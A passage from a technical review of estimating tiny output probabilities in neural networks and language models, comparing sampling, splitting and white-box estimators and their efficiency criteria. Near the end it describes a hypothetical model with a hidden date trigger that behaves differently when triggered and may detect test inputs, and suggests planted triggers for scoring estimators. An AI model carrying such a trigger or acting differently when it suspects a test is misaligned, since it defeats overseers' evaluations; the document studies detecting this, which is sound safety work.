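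The Center does not regard matching naive sampling as sufficient in practice. It expects an estimator that can match sampling on every network to do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones, at least when $\varepsilon$ isn't tiny. Its example is a catastrophe that occurs only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately and multiply them to get $10^{-18}$. That takes about three million samples, while naive sampling would need about $10^{18}$.

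The saving in this example depends on the independence being exact or nearly so. QLD relies on a similar assumption about $a$ and $b$, which limited its accuracy on trained networks. The Center's expectation is thus a research hypothesis about better explanations than QLD's. Testing it on rare events would require a loss based on the ratio of estimate to truth, like those in the two testbeds, because the principle's own bound can't distinguish a good estimate from zero.

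### A contest on random networks

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, ran a public contest to test the idea of competing with sampling. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites contestants to estimate the average outputs of randomly initialised networks from their weights. These are plain feedforward networks with ReLU units and Gaussian weights, like those for which Wilson Wu and colleagues developed their cumulant method. The inputs are also Gaussian, and contestants estimate the average activations of the units in the last layer.

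Contestants could use any method, including sampling. A program counted each entry's arithmetic operations, so faster hardware gave no advantage. For each network, the score was

$$\text{mean squared error} \times \max\left(0.5,\ \frac{\text{computation used}}{\text{budget}}\right),$$

and the lowest average score won. An entry that exceeded the budget or crashed on a network received a prediction of all zeros for it. For average activations, many of which are well above zero, this is a real penalty. For the probabilities in Wu and Hilton's testbed, all zeros would have a mean squared error below that of naive sampling.

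AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set the network size for the first round with prizes at 32 layers of 256 units. The reference values took about 15,000 times as much computation as an entry could use. For the second round, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) changed the size to 16 layers of 1,024 units and the budget to $2^{41}$ operations. At one multiplication and one addition per weight, this budget is enough to run $2^{16}$ inputs through the network, the same number as in Wu and Hilton's testbed. Submissions closed on October 17, 2026, and the two rounds offered $150,000 in prizes.

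Before the contest, the Alignment Research Center wrote that it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. AIcrowd reported that the best methods in the first round "tended to be based on variations of sampling". This result was provisional because the re-evaluation on private networks was still in progress.

The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower so that methods based on cumulants would be more competitive. This was reasonable because the theory behind those methods concerns wide networks of fixed depth, but it also means the organisers expected the ranking to depend on network shape. A result for 256 units and 32 layers may not hold for 1,024 units and 16 layers, just as the best method in Wu and Hilton's testbed changed with the number of layers.

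The second round also had stricter accounting. In the first round, entries could do calculations outside the counting program, and each second counted against their budget. The second round banned such calculations, so some entries that were valid in July became invalid.

Some participants published their methods. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaces random inputs with a fixed set of points chosen to average low-degree polynomials exactly. On 50 public networks, its squared error was 2.7 times lower than a Monte Carlo baseline's, and its score was 4.2 times lower after the credit for unused budget. A second-round entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), gives 75% weight to an estimate that tracks covariances from layer to layer and 25% to a sampling estimate.

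These write-ups may not represent the strongest entries. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a participant who reviewed 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The scores therefore identify many successful programs but don't explain why they work. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* describe separate discretionary prizes for the method that most improves the Center's understanding of the problem. For these prizes, the Center is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code, even though these may score well.

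## Whether variance is the error that matters

Bounded relative error and logarithmic efficiency both assume an unbiased estimator and constrain only its variance. In general, the average squared relative error of an estimate from $n$ independent draws has two parts:

$$\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\hat q}{q}-1\right)^2\right] = \frac{V}{n} + b^2.$$

Here $V$ is the relative variance of one draw, and $b$ is the relative bias, the gap between the average estimate and $q$ as a fraction of $q$. For estimators that work on a language model's activations, bias can contribute much more of the error than variance does. Importance sampling has no bias, but almost all of $V$ can come from draws that no realistic run will contain.

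### Runs that agree with each other

The losses that Parulekar and Liu report come from one run per token, so they checked how much the estimates varied between runs. They ran QLD and GA-AMLS, their splitting method on activation vectors, five times each on 264 target tokens. Of these, 240 were spread over the range of reference probabilities, with 24 for each of ten combinations of model and input distribution. The other 24 were tokens whose probabilities GA-AMLS had badly underestimated in its first run. If bad luck had caused those errors, new runs would have given higher and more scattered estimates.

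The five estimates for each token were close together. The table gives standard deviations of $\log_{10}\hat q$ and of its error, as ranges over the ten combinations.

| | GA-AMLS | QLD |
|---|---|---|
| Between runs on one token (median) | 0.00 to 0.10 | at most 0.04 |
| Between tokens, after averaging the runs | 0.7 to 3.1 | 0.6 to 1.8 |

A spread of 0.10 is a factor of about 1.26, 0.7 is a factor of 5, and 3.1 is a factor of more than 1,000. Run-to-run variation made up at most 1.2% of the variance of the log error in any combination. Noise in the reference probabilities can't explain the rest, because its standard deviation on this scale is at most about 0.19, even for the rarest tokens.

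The agreement between runs is roughly what the theory of splitting predicts. In the ideal algorithm, a level that keeps a fraction $p$ of $N$ particles adds about $(1-p)/(pN)$ to the relative variance. GA-AMLS has 2,000 particles and keeps 40% of them, so each level adds 0.00075. Reaching $q = 10^{-9}$ takes about 23 levels, for a total of 0.017. That is a relative error of 13%, or a spread of about 0.06 in $\log_{10}\hat q$. (The lowest observed medians are puzzling, since the formula gives about 0.04 even at $10^{-5}$.)

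GA-AMLS is an excellent estimator when judged by its variance. Using more particles would hardly improve it, because even eliminating run-to-run variation would lower the standard deviation of the log error by at most 0.6%.

### The probability that GA-AMLS estimates

GA-AMLS estimates $q_\pi$, the probability of a positive margin under its fitted distribution $\pi$. Its error is therefore a sum:

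$$\log_{10}\frac{\hat q}{q} = \log_{10}\frac{\hat q}{q_\pi} + \log_{10}\frac{q_\pi}{q}.$$

Splitting theory bounds the first term. The second term is the same in every run, regardless of the number of particles, and depends on how well $\pi$ matches the real activations far from their average.

A mismatch in the tails can easily change the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. GA-AMLS models each rescaled coordinate as a Student-t variable with five degrees of freedom, which exceeds 6 with probability $9 \times 10^{-4}$, while a standard normal variable does so with probability $10^{-9}$. Dependence between coordinates also affects the estimate. Two independent Student-t variables of this type both exceed 6 with probability $8.5 \times 10^{-7}$, but if they are uncorrelated and share a common random scale, they tend to be extreme together and the probability is about 60 times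 higher. GA-AMLS ignores this kind of dependence because it rescales the activations to remove correlations and then treats the coordinates as independent.

The errors could also have come from a Markov chain that moved too little at each level. Parulekar and Liu found no sign of this. The chain accepted close to the intended 57% of its moves, even in runs whose estimates were far too low, and the margin's autocorrelation faded within 9 to 13 steps, while each level ran for 900. These checks are not conclusive, because a chain stuck in one region can still move quickly within it.

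Their stronger evidence comes from changing $\pi$ while keeping the sampler fixed. They took 12 tokens from each of three input distributions on the 2-layer model and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. For hexadecimal text, the count was 0 with three degrees of freedom, 1 with the usual five, 6 with ten and 11 with a normal distribution. The count hardly changed for the other two input distributions. Letting the coordinates share a tail removed the one failure on hexadecimal text with five degrees of freedom, but this result comes from one run on one token.

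The comparison doesn't isolate the shape of the tail. A Student-t variable with $\nu$ degrees of freedom and scale 1 has variance $\nu/(\nu-2)$, so if the scale stayed at 1, the heavier-tailed versions of $\pi$ were also wider overall. Either way, changing $\pi$ shifted the estimates by orders of magnitude, and no measure of variance between runs would have shown this.

### A variance that ordinary runs never show

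The opposite failure occurs in the two-sided example, $\{Z > 5 \text{ or } Z < -5.5\}$ with proposal $N(5,1)$, where the relative variance is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that $5 \times 10^{26}$ draws are enough for the estimate to fall within 10% of $q$ with 95% confidence, but about 10,000 are enough.

Almost all of the variance comes from draws in the left-hand region. Each draw has a probability of $4 \times 10^{-26}$ of landing there. Ordinary runs contain no such draws, so their estimates settle about 6% too low.

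Whether this is acceptable depends on what the user wants. The table gives approximate figures for the estimate and the usual 95% confidence interval, which is calculated from the sample variance.

| Draws | Runs within 10% of $q$ | Intervals that contain $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 20% |
| 100,000 | nearly all | almost none |

With more draws, the estimate is more likely to fall within 10% of the true value, but the confidence interval also narrows around the wrong value. The theoretical variance greatly overstates the estimate's likely error, while the sample variance makes the interval too narrow.

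### Probabilistic efficiency

Bai and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on efficiency criteria, propose to measure closeness to $q$ directly. For a small $\varepsilon$, such as 5%, they define the minimal relative discrepancy of an estimate as

$$\delta_\varepsilon = \inf\{\delta > 0 : \Pr(|\hat q - q| > \delta q) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Here $\delta_\varepsilon$ is the relative accuracy that the estimator achieves with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Along a family of problems, an estimator is strongly probabilistically efficient if, for every $\varepsilon$, $\delta_\varepsilon$ tends to zero with a number of draws that grows more slowly than any power of $1/q$. It is weakly probabilistically efficient if the limit superior of $\delta_\varepsilon$ is below 1.

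Every logarithmically efficient estimator is also strongly probabilistically efficient, but the converse is false. To prove this kind of efficiency for a proposal that misses part of the event, Bai and colleagues split the event into a part with probability $q_1$, which the proposal handles well, and a remainder with probability $q_2$. Let $V_1$ be the relative variance of a draw when it counts only the first part, and let $\tilde p_2$ be the probability that a draw from the proposal lands in the remainder. Then

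$$\delta_\varepsilon \le \sqrt{\frac{V_1}{n(\varepsilon - n\tilde p_2)}} + \frac{q_2}{q}.$$

In the proof, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that the estimate of the first part is poor, and the probability that at least one of the $n$ draws lands in the remainder is at most $n\tilde p_2$. If neither happens, the only other error is the missing share $q_2/q$. The theorem assumes that $q_2/q$ and $n\tilde p_2$ tend to zero and that the estimator is logarithmically efficient for the first part.

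The inequality holds for a single problem, without taking a limit, whenever $n\tilde p_2$ is less than $\varepsilon$. In the two-sided example, it guarantees with 95% confidence an error of at most 17% from 10,000 draws and just under 10% from 100,000. Applying it to a language model, however, requires knowing how much of $q$ the proposal misses, which is usually as hard to find out as $q$ itself.

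Bai and colleagues also derive a rule for the standard large-deviations setting, in which probabilities fall exponentially and the event has finitely many dominating points. If one of these points is more likely than all the others, a proposal aimed at it alone is strongly probabilistically efficient. If several tie for most likely, the proposal must include all of them. The usual method includes every dominating point, regardless of its likelihood.

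This matters in high dimensions. Bai and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs to recognise handwritten digits, then estimated how often random noise changes its answer for one 784-pixel image. After a week of computation, the search had found 100 dominating points and was still incomplete. Proposals using 1 to 41 of these points gave nearly the same estimates, which agreed with naive sampling where that was feasible. In a test on a ten-step random walk, where the event's probability was about $9.5 \times 10^{-8}$, one dominating point gave an estimate of $9.15 \times 10^{-8}$ and all ten gave $9.23 \times 10^{-8}$. The interval from one point was half as wide as the interval from all ten.

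These two tests are easier than the two-sided example. In the digit problem, about 20% of the probability lay outside the half-space of the first dominating point, and nearly 1% of the proposal's draws still landed there. A sample of 10,000 contains dozens of such draws, so the proposal doesn't really miss the other dominating points. As a result, the obvious way to split the event does not satisfy the theorem's conditions at these sample sizes. Bai and colleagues had to choose a different remainder, containing only the inputs with excessive weights. For the random walk, that remainder held less than a ten-millionth of the probability, and 10,000 draws had less than a 1% chance of reaching it.

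In a third test, the proposal did omit a region that mattered. The random walk could now cross a boundary on either side with equal probability, but the proposal aimed at only one side, so the estimates were about half the true values. When the true probability was $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$, the estimate was $9.4 \times 10^{-8}$, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 7%.

### What the new criterion leaves open

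Probabilistic efficiency is still a property of a family. It is less sensitive to the choice of family than logarithmic efficiency, since the two-sided estimator meets the strong version on both families that gave opposite results under the logarithmic criterion. But a third family, with a left-hand threshold of $-(\gamma + 2.5/\gamma)$, also has its threshold at $-5.5$ when $\gamma = 5$. On that family the missing share tends to about 8%, so the estimator is only weakly efficient.

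Asymptotic efficiency can also be a poor guide until the probability is extremely small. Bai and colleagues consider an event equivalent to $\{Z > 4 \text{ or } Z < -4.04\}$, with a proposal centred on 4. A run of 1,000 draws practically always misses the left-hand region, so its estimate is about 46% too low. If both thresholds move outward in proportion, the estimator is strongly efficient, but the left-hand region's share of the probability doesn't fall to 5% until the total probability is about $10^{-65}$.

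Confidence intervals have a similar problem. In the one-sided random walk test, the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true probability fell from 93% to 89% as the event became rarer. It reached 95% only at a probability near $10^{-25}$.

Bai and colleagues present their criterion as a complement to variance-based ones, for problems where finding every dominating point is infeasible. They warn that a user can't repair a bad estimate by drawing more samples, because the theory requires a moderate sample size. L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe an earlier criterion, by Boots and Shahabuddin, that also ignores a part of the event with a relatively small probability but still uses logarithmic efficiency for the rest.

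The weak version also doesn't ensure an estimate of the right magnitude, though Bai and colleagues justify it by the need for one. An estimator that always reports $q/1000$ has a discrepancy of 0.999 and passes, while one that always reports $2q$ has a discrepancy of 1 and fails. The first error is worse when $q$ is the probability of a dangerous output.

### Higher moments

L'Ecuyer and colleagues made the classical criteria stricter. They define the relative moment of order $k$ as $\mathbb E[Y^k]/q^k$ and require it to stay bounded as the event becomes rarer. For $k = 2$ this is bounded relative error. Logarithmic efficiency has a corresponding version for each $k$.

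Their reason is that users have to estimate the variance from the same sample, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the fourth moment. In the one-sided example, $\Pr(Z > 5)$ with proposal $N(5,1)$, the fourth relative moment is about 570. With the 570 draws needed for 10% accuracy, the sample variance has a relative error of about 14%, which is good enough for a confidence interval.

A small variance doesn't guarantee small higher moments. L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe a machine with two components of each of two types, which fails when both components of one type are down. The probability $q$ that it fails before all the components are working again is about $\varepsilon^6$. Under one proposal, the relative error tends to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, which is better than bounded relative error. But this proposal samples one path to failure with probability about $\varepsilon^{12}$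 and gives it a weight of about $\varepsilon^{-4}q$, so the path contributes about $\varepsilon^{12-4k}$ to the relative moment of order $k$. This contribution tends to zero for $k = 2$ but grows without limit for $k = 4$. Sampling the path with probability $\varepsilon^8$ instead fixes the problem at every order.

A related condition, bounded normal approximation, requires $\mathbb E|Y-q|^3/\sigma^3$ to stay bounded as the event becomes rarer. The error in the normal approximation used for confidence intervals then shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ at every level of rarity.

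Higher moments magnify the problem of a missed region. In the two-sided example, the fourth relative moment is about $10^{91}$. That value would clearly warn anyone who could calculate it, but an ordinary sample contains no left-hand draws and would give an estimate in the hundreds. For GA-AMLS, higher moments would make the agreement between runs look even more convincing than the variance does.

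### Computing time

The second kind of repair multiplies the relative variance by the average computing time of a draw, as the bounded relative efficiency of Cancela and colleagues does. They needed this criterion because their accelerated sampler for networks never has bounded relative error. If we count the copies it skips, its relative variance per copy is about $1/q$, the same as for naive sampling, and it only saves computing time.

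L'Ecuyer and colleagues accept the need to count computing time but warn that multiplying the variance by the average computing time "could even be misleading". A draw's computing time may be random and may grow as the event becomes rarer, so a fixed budget may be too small to complete even one draw. Suppose a draw takes time $1/q$ and has relative variance $q$. The product is always 1, but any fixed budget is too small for one draw once $q$ is small enough. Multiplying by the average time also fails for higher moments, because doubling the number of draws doesn't halve them.

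Bias breaks the rule in another way. If each draw takes time $c$, multiplying the whole squared error by the total time $nc$ gives

$$nc\left(\frac{V}{n}+b^2\right) = c\,(V + nb^2).$$

If estimators are unbiased, the product of mean squared error and computing time doesn't depend on the number of draws $n$, so we can compare them without fixing a budget. Bias makes this product grow with $n$, and the better of two estimators can then change with the budget. If GA-AMLS and QLD varied equally between runs, variance multiplied by computing time would be 300 to 400 times lower for QLD, the ratio of their computing times, regardless of which was closer to the truth.

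### Proposals learned from data

*Probabilistic Bounded Relative Error for Rare Event Simulation Learning Techniques* (Tuffin and Ridder, 2012) deals with a different source of randomness, the preliminary simulation that many methods use to choose the proposal. Once the proposal is fixed, the estimate is unbiased, but its relative error depends on what the preliminary simulation found.

The paper's example is the probability that an exponential variable with mean 1 is below 0.01, which is just under 1%. The proposal is another exponential distribution, whose rate is learned from 1,000 preliminary draws, only about ten of which fall below 0.01. The best rate is about 160. In 100 repetitions, the learned rate was 158 in the best case and 492 in the worst. The worst case had about 8.5 times the variance of the best, but still less than a twentieth of the variance of naive sampling.

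Tuffin and Ridder therefore ask for bounded relative error with high probability over the learning stage. In the weak version, for every $\alpha$ below 1 there must be a constant $K$ such that, at each level of rarity, the learned proposal has a relative error of at most $K$ with probability greater than $\alpha$. In the strong version, the same bound must hold at all levels at once with probability greater than $\alpha$. A third version bounds the average squared relative error, and this bound also controls the accuracy of the whole procedure.

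This suits methods such as those of Yang and colleagues, who train a copy of a language model to serve as the proposal. But the definitions don't limit the effort spent on learning. At $q = 10^{-9}$, 1,000 naive preliminary draws would almost certainly contain no hits. Tuffin and Ridder acknowledge that a truly robust method would also need to bound this preliminary effort.

### Criteria for a biased estimator

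Most of these repairs can't drop the assumption of unbiasedness, because it excludes estimators that are consistently wrong. For example, an estimator could return zero in every run, or $q/1000$, or $1000q$. The $q/1000$ estimator resembles GA-AMLS on its worst tokens. The table shows which criteria these three estimators would meet along a family without that assumption.

| Criterion | Always $0$ | Always $q/1000$ | Always $1000q$ |
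|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded relative error, including the cost-normalised and learned-proposal versions | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Bounded relative moments of any order | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Logarithmic efficiency | Undefined | Pass | Pass |
| Weak probabilistic efficiency | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Strong probabilistic efficiency | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Vanishing relative centred moments | Fail | Fail | Fail |

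The last criterion also comes from L'Ecuyer and colleagues, who define it for unbiased estimators. It requires $\mathbb E|Y/q - 1|^k$ to tend to zero. It still makes sense for a biased estimator because it measures distance from the true probability rather than from the estimator's own average. Strong probabilistic efficiency also makes sense for a biased estimator. GA-AMLS would meet either criterion only if $q_\pi/q$ tended to 1 as the event became rarer, and no theorem about the fitted distribution shows that it does.

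For a single network, the discrepancy $\delta_\varepsilon$ at a stated budget is more useful than its limit. It applies to both biased and unbiased estimators, and with $|\ln(\hat q/q)|$ in place of $|\hat q - q|/q$, it would be the same for an underestimate and an overestimate by the same factor. Repeated runs of GA-AMLS nearly agree, so the estimator's discrepancy on a given token is close to $|q_\pi/q - 1|$, which can be calculated only when $q$ is already known.

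## Whether scores on checkable probabilities carry over to rarer ones

The best argument for asymptotic criteria is that the probabilities of most concern are too small to check. Wu and Hilton ran each model 4.3 billion times per input distribution, which let them measure probabilities only down to about $10^{-9}$. A ranking of estimators on tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ covers only those tokens unless there is some reason to extend it, whereas a limit theorem covers every probability below some threshold, including $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-30}$.

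Such small probabilities matter partly because, as Angell and colleagues point out, even rare behaviours will occur when people query models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, an output with a probability of $10^{-9}$ per query appears about once a day. At $10^{-15}$, it appears about once in 2,700 years, which would hardly matter if the inputs never changed. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives changes in the inputs as the main reason to study tiny probabilities.

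The only obstacle to this argument is that its theorems don't apply to language models. The theorems for output thresholds need an output without a maximum, and those for input noise need continuous inputs. So in practice, the alternative to a benchmark is to measure how an estimator's error or the computation it needs changes as events become rarer, and extrapolate.

### A fitted exponent

Suppose we measure the number of draws $n$ that an estimator needs for a set accuracy, at many values of $q$, and fit

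$$n \approx C\,q^{-r}.$$

For an unbiased estimator, the second moment then behaves like $q^{2-r}$, so the logarithmic ratio tends to $2 - r$. Naive sampling has $r = 1$. Logarithmic efficiency and bounded relative error both correspond to $r = 0$, so the exponent doesn't distinguish the two criteria.

QLD, which combines $n$ activations into $n^2$ synthetic ones, has $r = 1/2$ at best. Even if all $n^2$ combinations were independent, the estimate's relative variance would be about $1/(n^2q)$, so $n$ would have to be at least of order $q^{-1/2}$ to keep this bounded. QLD achieves $r = 1/2$ if the event requires one condition on the component $a$ and another on the component $b$, each with probability $\sqrt q$.

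Other events are harder. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent standard normal variables, and let the event be $a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta > T$, so that $q$ is roughly $e^{-T^2/2}$. Among $n$ draws, the largest $a$ and the largest $b$ are both near $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The best combination therefore reaches the event when $(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)\sqrt{2\ln n} \ge T$, or

$$n \approx q^{-1/(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2}.$$

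The exponent is $1/2$ when $a$ and $b$ count equally, $5/9$ when one counts twice as much as the other, and 1 when only one counts. Wu and Hilton give the same exponents for even and uneven splits. But these exponents describe how many draws are needed to get any positive estimate. To keep the relative standard deviation fixed in the even case, $n$ must grow like $q^{-2/3}$, because a single very large $a$ can succeed with many values of $b$.

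The table gives the cost when $C = 100$, the constant for naive sampling at 10% accuracy.

| $r$ | Example | Draws at $q = 10^{-9}$ | Draws at $q = 10^{-15}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Naive sampling | $10^{11}$ | $10^{17}$ |
| 2/3 | QLD, even normal split | $10^{8}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| 1/2 | QLD at best | 3.2 million | 3.2 billion |
| 0 | Bounded relative error | 100 | 100 |

At a probability of $10^{-15}$, an exponent of $1/2$ would require about three quarters as many model runs as one of Wu and Hilton's reference measurements. That would take a lot of compute but is possible, while naive sampling is infeasible.

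An exponent measured over a finite range is rarely exactly zero, even for a logarithmically efficient estimator. As the probability falls from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-15}$, the number of draws needed rises from 690 to about 920 for the shifted normal proposal, an exponent of 0.02, and from 45,000 to 123,000 for ideal splitting, an exponent of 0.07. Both are excellent results, so a small positive exponent shouldn't count against a method.

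For a biased estimator, there may be no $n$ to fit. QLD's error levels off as the number of samples grows, so no number of samples achieves 10% accuracy on a token whose bias exceeds 10%. One can still fix the number of samples and fit the error against $q$, but that slope has no counterpart in the classical criteria.

### Target tokens as an index

The natural data for such a fit are one model's target tokens, ordered from common to rare. Sampling error in the fitted line would be manageable. For example, if 256 tokens have probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, and the compute needed for each token typically differs from the line by a factor of 10, the exponent has a standard error of about 0.05. Extending the line from the middle of the range to $10^{-15}$ then gives an average compute requirement that is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7, although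 a single token at $10^{-15}$ could easily be off by a factor of 10.

That calculation assumes that the line continues, and there is little reason to expect this for tokens. In the normal example, increasing $\gamma$ produces a rarer event of the same kind, but two tokens with similar probabilities may be rare for unrelated reasons. One may need an unusual combination of words, and another may be rare because the model gives some competitor a slightly higher score on almost every input. If the first kind makes up a larger share of tokens at $10^{-9}$ than at $10^{-5}$, the slope reflects a change in the mix of tokens as well as the effect of rarity.

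The vocabulary is also finite, and the measured range covers only four powers of ten, so extending the line to $10^{-15}$ means extrapolating over six more. Below about $10^{-9}$ we can't order the tokens, because most of them never appear in the reference run and ordering them requires knowing $q$.

Estimates of zero cause another problem because they can't be placed on a logarithmic scale. Leaving them out keeps only the tokens on which the estimator succeeded, which would make the rarest tokens look easier to estimate than they are.

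Still, some choices carry over to rarer tokens. Parulekar and Liu selected GA-AMLS's settings on 100 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, which naive sampling can measure with little compute. In that range, versions that fitted a normal distribution to the activations had a median of about five times the loss of matching versions that used the heavier-tailed Student-t. The normal distribution also did much worse on the rarer hexadecimal tokens. Wu and Hilton likewise tuned the temperatures of their importance samplers on more common tokens. Such tuning requires only that the better setting stay better on rarer tokens, which is a weaker requirement than a constant slope.

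### How the errors change with rarity

Parulekar and Liu also split the testbed into bands by how often each token appeared in the reference run. The table gives the average loss at $\alpha = 1.5$, the roughly symmetric setting.

| Reference probability | 1 layer: QLD | 1 layer: GA-AMLS | 2 layers: QLD | 2 layers: GA-AMLS | 4 layers: QLD | 4 layers: GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2$ to $4.7\times10^{-9}$ | 139 | 18 | 108 | 18 | 95 | 19 |
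| $4.7\times10^{-9}$ to $1.2\times10^{-8}$ | 96 | 19 | 76 | 17 | 72 | 16 |
| $1.2$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$ | 73 | 16 | 51 | 21 | 45 | 12 |
| $4.7\times10^{-8}$ to $4.7\times10^{-7}$ | 34 | 21 | 36 | 28 | 33 | 20 |
| Above $4.7\times10^{-7}$ | 14 | 13 | 15 | 89 | 10 | 31 |

QLD's loss rises steadily as tokens get rarer, at every model size. Its errors are mostly overestimates, so each loss can be converted into a typical factor of overestimation. For the 4-layer model, overestimating every token's probability by a factor of 46 would give a loss of 10, and a factor of about 2,500 would give a loss of 95.

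These numbers allow a small test of extrapolation. For the 4-layer model, a straight line on logarithmic axes through the two most common bands predicts an overestimate by a factor of about 8,000 in the rarest band. The observed factor is about 2,500. The line correctly predicts an overestimate, but its size is wrong by a factor of about 3 after extrapolating over less than two powers of ten. A probability of $10^{-15}$ is more than six powers of ten below the most common band not used to fit the line.

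With $2^{32}$ synthetic activations, QLD also cannot return a positive estimate below $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$. For a token with probability $10^{-15}$, it would return either zero or an estimate at least 230,000 times too high. Scores on probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ do not show this limit.

Importance sampling fails in the other direction, since ITGIS and MHIS often return exactly zero for the rarest tokens.

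GA-AMLS looks steadier, partly because of the loss function. The constant $\eta$, which keeps the loss finite at zero, also limits the penalty for severely underestimating rare tokens. With the value Parulekar and Liu use at $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate of zero has a loss of about 3,400 for a token at $10^{-5}$ but only 30 at $10^{-9}$. In the rarest band, an estimator that always returned zero would have a loss between 33 and 69 on every token, well below QLD's average for all three models. GA-AMLS's average of 18 or 19 is lower still, so its advantage there is real. But the severe underestimates that raise its average to 89 on common tokens would barely raise its average on rare ones.

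The overall ranking therefore depends on which tokens are included. With all tokens included, GA-AMLS was slightly ahead on the 2-layer model. When Parulekar and Liu drop tokens with fewer than 50 appearances, QLD leads on that model, with an average of about 31 against 51 for GA-AMLS (pooled from their bands). GA-AMLS stays ahead on the other two models even without those tokens.

Parulekar and Liu also tried giving rarer tokens more weight. At $\alpha = 1.5$, GA-AMLS then beats QLD even without the least reliable references. At $\alpha = 2$, which penalises underestimates more heavily, the extra weight narrows QLD's lead but doesn't reverse it. So even within the range that the references cover, which method is better on rarer tokens depends on the choice of penalty.

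GA-AMLS also shows how a compute exponent can be misleading. It needs about 38 levels to reach $10^{-15}$, compared with 23 for $10^{-9}$. Its computation therefore rises by only two thirds over six powers of ten, which gives a nearly ideal exponent of about 0.04. But this exponent only describes the computation needed to estimate the probability under the fitted distribution, and the calculation does not limit how far this is from $q$.

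### How the ranking changes with model size

Someone using these scores on a deployed model would have to extrapolate in size as well as in rarity. On Wu and Hilton's corrected scores, ITGIS was the best method for one layer and MHIS was the best for two and four. Parulekar and Liu's raw scores at $\alpha = 1.5$ reproduce the crossover:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
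| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |

Results under two very different scoring rules agree, which is good evidence that ITGIS performs relatively worse as depth increases, as we would expect from Wu and Hilton's explanation in terms of linear approximation.

For QLD, the scoring rules disagree. Its corrected loss rises with depth, while its raw loss falls. One possible reason is that QLD's overestimates are smaller on deeper models but harder to remove with a single fitted formula. (The bug fix also affects only the raw scores.)

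Three models with one, two and four layers can't establish a trend for models with dozens of layers. Parulekar and Liu say it is untested whether their results hold at modern scale, including whether their fitted distribution remains adequate.

### Events that no trend leads to

Both a limit theorem and a fitted slope assume that less rare events resemble the one of interest. Some events violate this completely.

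The milder case is Wu and Hilton's example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. SHA-256, for instance, produces 256 bits that look random. If the bits behave like fair coin tosses, the probability that the first $k$ are all zero is $2^{-k}$, which is about $10^{-6}$ for $k = 20$ and $10^{-15}$ for $k = 50$.

This sequence of events is perfectly regular, but sampling can't exploit the regularity. Knowing an input whose hash starts with 49 zeros doesn't help to find one whose hash starts with 50, so importance sampling has no good proposal. Splitting doesn't help either, because a small change to the input produces an entirely new hash. An exponent fitted at small $k$ would be near 1, correctly implying that sampling is infeasible at $k = 50$. But someone who recognises the hash function in the model's weights can immediately write down the probability, $2^{-50}$.

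For one complete hash, $2^{-256}$ is only a best guess at the probability. There are about $7 \times 10^{46}$ strings of ten tokens and $10^{77}$ possible hashes, so almost every hash has a true probability of exactly zero on such strings. If all strings are equally likely, the few hashes that do occur each have a probability far above $2^{-256}$. The guess matches the average probability over all hashes but is wrong for each one, so a loss based on the ratio of estimate to truth would penalize it on every hash.

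Hilton's other example is a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032. It behaves exactly as its developers want unless the check is positive, in which case it does something completely different. Changing the dates in some newspaper articles may not be enough to trigger the different behavior, because a capable model could detect other inconsistencies and infer that the input is a test.

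Extrapolating a measured trend can underestimate the probability of a rare output. Suppose that on ordinary inputs the target token's margin is normal with mean $-20$ and standard deviation 3, and that one input in a billion contains enough evidence that the year is 2032 to make the model output the target token. The margin exceeds $-15$ on 4.8% of inputs, $-10$ on 0.04% and $-5$ on about 3 in ten million. A hundred million samples would match the normal curve at all three levels and would probably contain no triggering input. Extending the curve to zero gives a probability of $1.3 \times 10^{-11}$ for the target token, but the true probability is about $10^{-9}$, nearly 80 times higher.

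If the trigger had a probability of $10^{-20}$ instead, the extrapolation would be almost exactly right for the test distribution but useless in 2032, when nearly every input would activate the trigger.

A theorem about high thresholds doesn't help here. Deo and Murthy's method uses moderately large outputs to locate larger ones, but ordinary inputs give no information about the hidden condition. The exhaustive search for dominating points would find the condition in a small piecewise linear network with Gaussian inputs, but it would do so by examining the network's parameters, without relying on a limit.

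Events of this kind suggest a way to score estimators on probabilities too small to measure by counting. One could build a model with a planted trigger, such as a sequence of five tokens that each have a probability of one in a thousand. If the model outputs the target token only after that sequence, $q$ is $10^{-15}$ by construction. However, a good score on planted triggers might not carry over to conditions that a model acquired during training, because those could be much harder to recognise in its weights.

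### Doubts about feasibility and the reply

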